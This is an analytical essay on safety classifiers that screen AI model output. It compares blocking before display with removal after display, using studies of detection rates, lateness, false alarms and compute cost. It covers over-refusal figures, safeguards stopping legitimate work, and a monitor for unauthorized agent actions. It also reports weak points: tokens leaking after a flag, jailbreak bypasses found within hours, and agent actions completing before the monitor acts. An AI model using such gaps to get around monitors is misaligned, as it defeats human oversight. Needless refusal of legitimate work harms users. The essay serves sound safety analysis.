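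OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the model pauses and checks in the same way. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 namesakes, so presumably Sol has the pause and Luna doesn't.

### How much gets through

Sharma and colleagues tested whether their classifier stops answers soon enough, using 10,000 outputs from attempts to get around a model's safeguards and obtain information about chemical weapons. The system blocked 96.7% of them. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, the researchers cut it off at the token that triggered the block and had a language model judge whether the part a user would have seen was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

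If every attempt that the system failed to block was harmful, about 4.5% of attempts obtained harmful output (3.3% were missed and 1.17% were blocked too late). Nearly 99% of the blocks came in time, but that figure overstates how often the output classifier acted in time, because it includes requests that the input classifier blocked before the model wrote anything.

An accident during earlier testing showed how much a short delay can matter. Anthropic had invited people to try to get past a prototype, and only one report seemed to have succeeded on all ten test questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this apparent success to a setup mistake that let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or a little under 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. This is a single case, but Microsoft's asynchronous filter can signal a problem even later, after about 170 words.

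Most other researchers report a different score, F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags) and is high only if both are. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a Streaming Content Monitor whose macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, was above 0.95. It stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped over 80% of them within the first 30% of their tokens.

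This shows that the monitor usually classifies an answer correctly early on, but the researchers didn't measure how much harm the first 18% of the answer had done. The harmful answers in their data average about 415 words, so 18% is around 75 words. Harmful words were spread fairly evenly through these answers, so a reader would often have seen some of them by then.

Kavumba and colleagues report that, of 813 unsafe answers, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. They count a stop as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence in which the answer becomes unsafe. Stopping there works very well when the answer is a twenty-step procedure. But if that sentence contains the one fact the reader was missing, the reader gets it and the stop still counts as on time.

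HaloGuard 2.0, the classifier that Lenin and colleagues trained, averages an F1 of 83.6 out of 100 on six sets of test answers, compared with 81.9 for StreamGuard. An unsafe answer counts as caught no matter when the classifier flags it, so these scores don't measure how early the flag comes. Both scores are lower than the Streaming Content Monitor's, but Li and colleagues tested their monitor on answers from the same collection they had trained it on, which is usually easier.

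Lenin and colleagues also found a reason to distrust very early stops. They tested the first version of their classifier on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had mostly learned to classify the request rather than the answer. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe answers were unsafe from the first token, so training did little to make it use later tokens.

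A classifier like this appears to catch harmful answers quickly, but it also cuts off a good answer to a nurse's question about overdoses. Further training on examples based on its mistakes raised the average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6 and removed 38% of the false positives.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports only how often its monitoring detects a problem. On a deliberately difficult set of high-risk conversations, the monitoring flagged 94.8% of those about biology and 80.6% of those about cybersecurity. Such figures overstate how well a safeguard works against people trying to get past it. The UK AI Security Institute found general ways around the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours, although its testers could see the monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker can't. OpenAI worked to fix the specific problems, but the institute expects further testing to find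 similar ones.

### What blocking costs

Scoring each token takes little time. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for StreamGuard and similar classifiers. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, or about a tenth of a second for a 300-token answer, when it checks 64 answers at once on one Nvidia H100 chip.

A second check takes longer. The notice in Codex includes an option to retry the request on Luna, which is faster and less capable. Some people wait more than others because an account with many recent risky-looking requests can temporarily get additional checks on every request, whatever the subject.

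The classifiers in Sharma and colleagues' system also added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up led by Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, describes an arrangement that needs much less. A small classifier screens all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can be less accurate and flag too much without annoying users.

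Together with other savings, this made the system use 5.4 times less compute than one large classifier for everything. The final version does its first screening with activations that the guarded model computes anyway, and uses 40 times less compute.

The same work reports far fewer wrongly blocked answers in later versions. The prototype that outsiders attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. The next version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million answers, and the 2026 system flags 0.05% of traffic, or 500 per million. Chemistry questions are wrongly blocked more often than average, at least in the version with the 0.38-point increase.

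When harmful answers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Li and colleagues let the operator choose how many harmful tokens the monitor must find before it stops an answer. With a threshold of one token, recall is about 99% and precision about 84%. With a threshold of ten, recall falls to about 91% and precision rises to about 98%.

But 44% of the answers in their data were harmful. The ten-token setting works out to a false alarm on roughly 1.5% of harmless answers, so if only one answer in a thousand were harmful, about 94% of the answers it stopped would be harmless.

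Astra's safeguards are stricter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they also stop more legitimate requests. In a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running AI agent tasks and work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that looks for unauthorized actions by the model. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks running through OpenAI's developer interface stop.

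### Comparing the harm that remains

Let H be the harm a bad answer does if nothing checks it. Suppose blocking catches a share d_b of the bad answers and, when it fires, avoids a share e of the harm. The answers it misses do all their harm, and the ones it catches do a little, because the user may have read the beginning. The average harm left is

(1 − d_b)H + d_b(1 − e)H = H(1 − d_b·e)

Removal leaves harm of H(1 − d_r·S), where d_r is removal's own detection rate and S, the share of harm undone, replaces e.

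As an invented example, suppose blocking catches 90% of bad answers, the later check catches 97% because it can read the complete answer, and e is 0.98. Sharma and colleagues' test suggests a value of e close to this.

| Design | Harm left |
|---|---|
| Blocking | 0.12H |
| Removal, S = 1 | 0.03H |
| Removal, S = 0.3 | 0.71H |
| Removal, S = 0.1 | 0.90H |

Removal leaves less harm than blocking only if S is above 0.91. Even if the later check caught every bad answer, S would have to be above 0.88. A blocking system would do about as well as removal if it caught only 30% of bad answers when S is 0.3, or only 10% when S is 0.1.

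A silent deletion is unlikely to reach an S of 0.91, since even a bare correction reached only about 0.1 in the warehouse story. The long corrections in the chatbot experiments did exceed 0.91 for belief, so a service that knew exactly what was false, and could explain it before the reader acted, might do better by correcting the answer than by blocking it.

The assumed gap in detection also probably overstates the advantage of removal. Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on complete answers does worse on partial ones, with macro F1 falling from 98.2 to 87.8 for one model. A monitor of the same size that they trained for partial answers scored 97.9. HaloGuard 2.0 roughly matches the best classifiers that wait for the whole answer. Reading the whole answer seems to add little if the classifier has been trained to judge partial ones.

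If the later check is better, the service can hold the answer and run that check first, though readers then wait longer. Then e is 1 and the remaining harm is 0.03H regardless of what readers remember, the same as for removal with an S of 1.

The value of e can be much lower than 0.98 when a dangerous idea fits in one sentence. But even at e = 0.5, blocking leaves 0.55H, which is better than removal at S = 0.3.

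Detection rates can also be far lower than 90% for other kinds of harm. Both checks could miss an answer that misleads through its choice of true statements, as GPT-4o's answers sometimes did when it was told to make only true statements.

### Adding the cost of false alarms

So far blocking looks much better, but the comparison has left out the good answers that each design takes away. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. Blocking wrongly stops 0.5% of the harmless ones, about 500. The later check, with more to go on, wrongly removes 0.1%, about 100. If the cost of losing one good answer is 1, the total cost depends on how bad a harmful answer is:

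| Harm of one bad answer | No check | Blocking | Removal, S = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 524 | 242 |
| 5 | 500 | 559 | 455 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 736 | 1,518 |

(Each total adds the harm left by the 100 bad answers to the cost of the good answers lost.)

Doing nothing is best for trivial harms. Removal after display is best for a narrow range of more serious harms, and blocking before display is best once showing a bad answer is about seven times as bad as losing a good one. Almost anything that could injure somebody is well above that threshold, but a rude word or a definition of "gyatt" probably isn't.

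The table makes removal look slightly worse than it is, because someone who reads a good answer before it disappears keeps most of the benefit, for the same reason that removing a bad one leaves most of the harm. However, the reader may take the removal as a sign that the good answer was wrong.

### A later check as a second layer

A service can use both designs, and then the later check only has to deal with what blocking missed. If it catches a share d_2 of those answers, the harm left is

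H(1 − d_b·e − (1 − d_b)·d_2·S)

In the example, blocking misses 10% of bad answers. If the later check catches everything that blocking catches and raises the total to 97%, it catches 70% of the answers blocking misses, so d_2 is 0.7. Adding the later check then reduces the remaining harm from 0.118H to 0.111H if S is 0.1, and to 0.097H if S is 0.3. If the correction is good enough to give an S of 1, the remaining harm falls to 0.048H, less than half of what remains with blocking alone.

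All this depends on the later check having information that the first one lacked. Running the same classifier again on the same text gives a d_2 of 0. *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows that extra context can help. Anthropic's older output classifier read only the answer. When the researchers replaced the old pair of classifiers with one that judged the answer alongside the request, attackers found 2.2 times fewer serious weaknesses per attempt, though some of the improvement may have come from using a larger model to check the answers.

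The check after display also has false alarms, which must be weighed against its small benefit. Of the 100 bad answers in the example, blocking misses 10, and the later check catches 7 of those. With an S of 0.3, removing those 7 undoes the harm of 2.1 bad answers. If the check also wrongly removes 100 good answers, it is worth having only when a bad answer is at least 48 times as harmful as losing a good one, before counting the cost of running the check. A correction with an S of 1 lowers that threshold to 14. A narrower check that wrongly removed 10 good answers instead of 100 would lower both thresholds tenfold, as long as it still caught the same 7 bad ones.

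If the better-informed check takes only a few seconds, the service should pause the answer and run the check before showing any more, as GPT-5.6 does. The harm avoided then depends on e, not on S. But the second check runs only on answers that the first classifier flags, which is a good reason to make the first classifier oversensitive.

Checking after display makes sense when the information needed to judge an output doesn't exist yet. A user may report that an answer was wrong, a fact may change, or later questions in a conversation may reveal what the earlier ones were for.

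Astra's monitor for unauthorized actions is a late check of this kind. It reviews the model's reasoning and actions while an agent works, and can pause or end the conversation if it detects a serious problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company runs the monitor whenever outside users have Astra use tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. If an agent has already sent private data to a stranger, stopping it doesn't bring the data back, but it can prevent another transfer.

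The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts the harm of one answer at a time. In its plans for guarding against biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one safeguard, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps. If a later check catches someone on the third of fifty questions and the company closes the account, that person keeps the first three answers but can't get the other 47 from that account.
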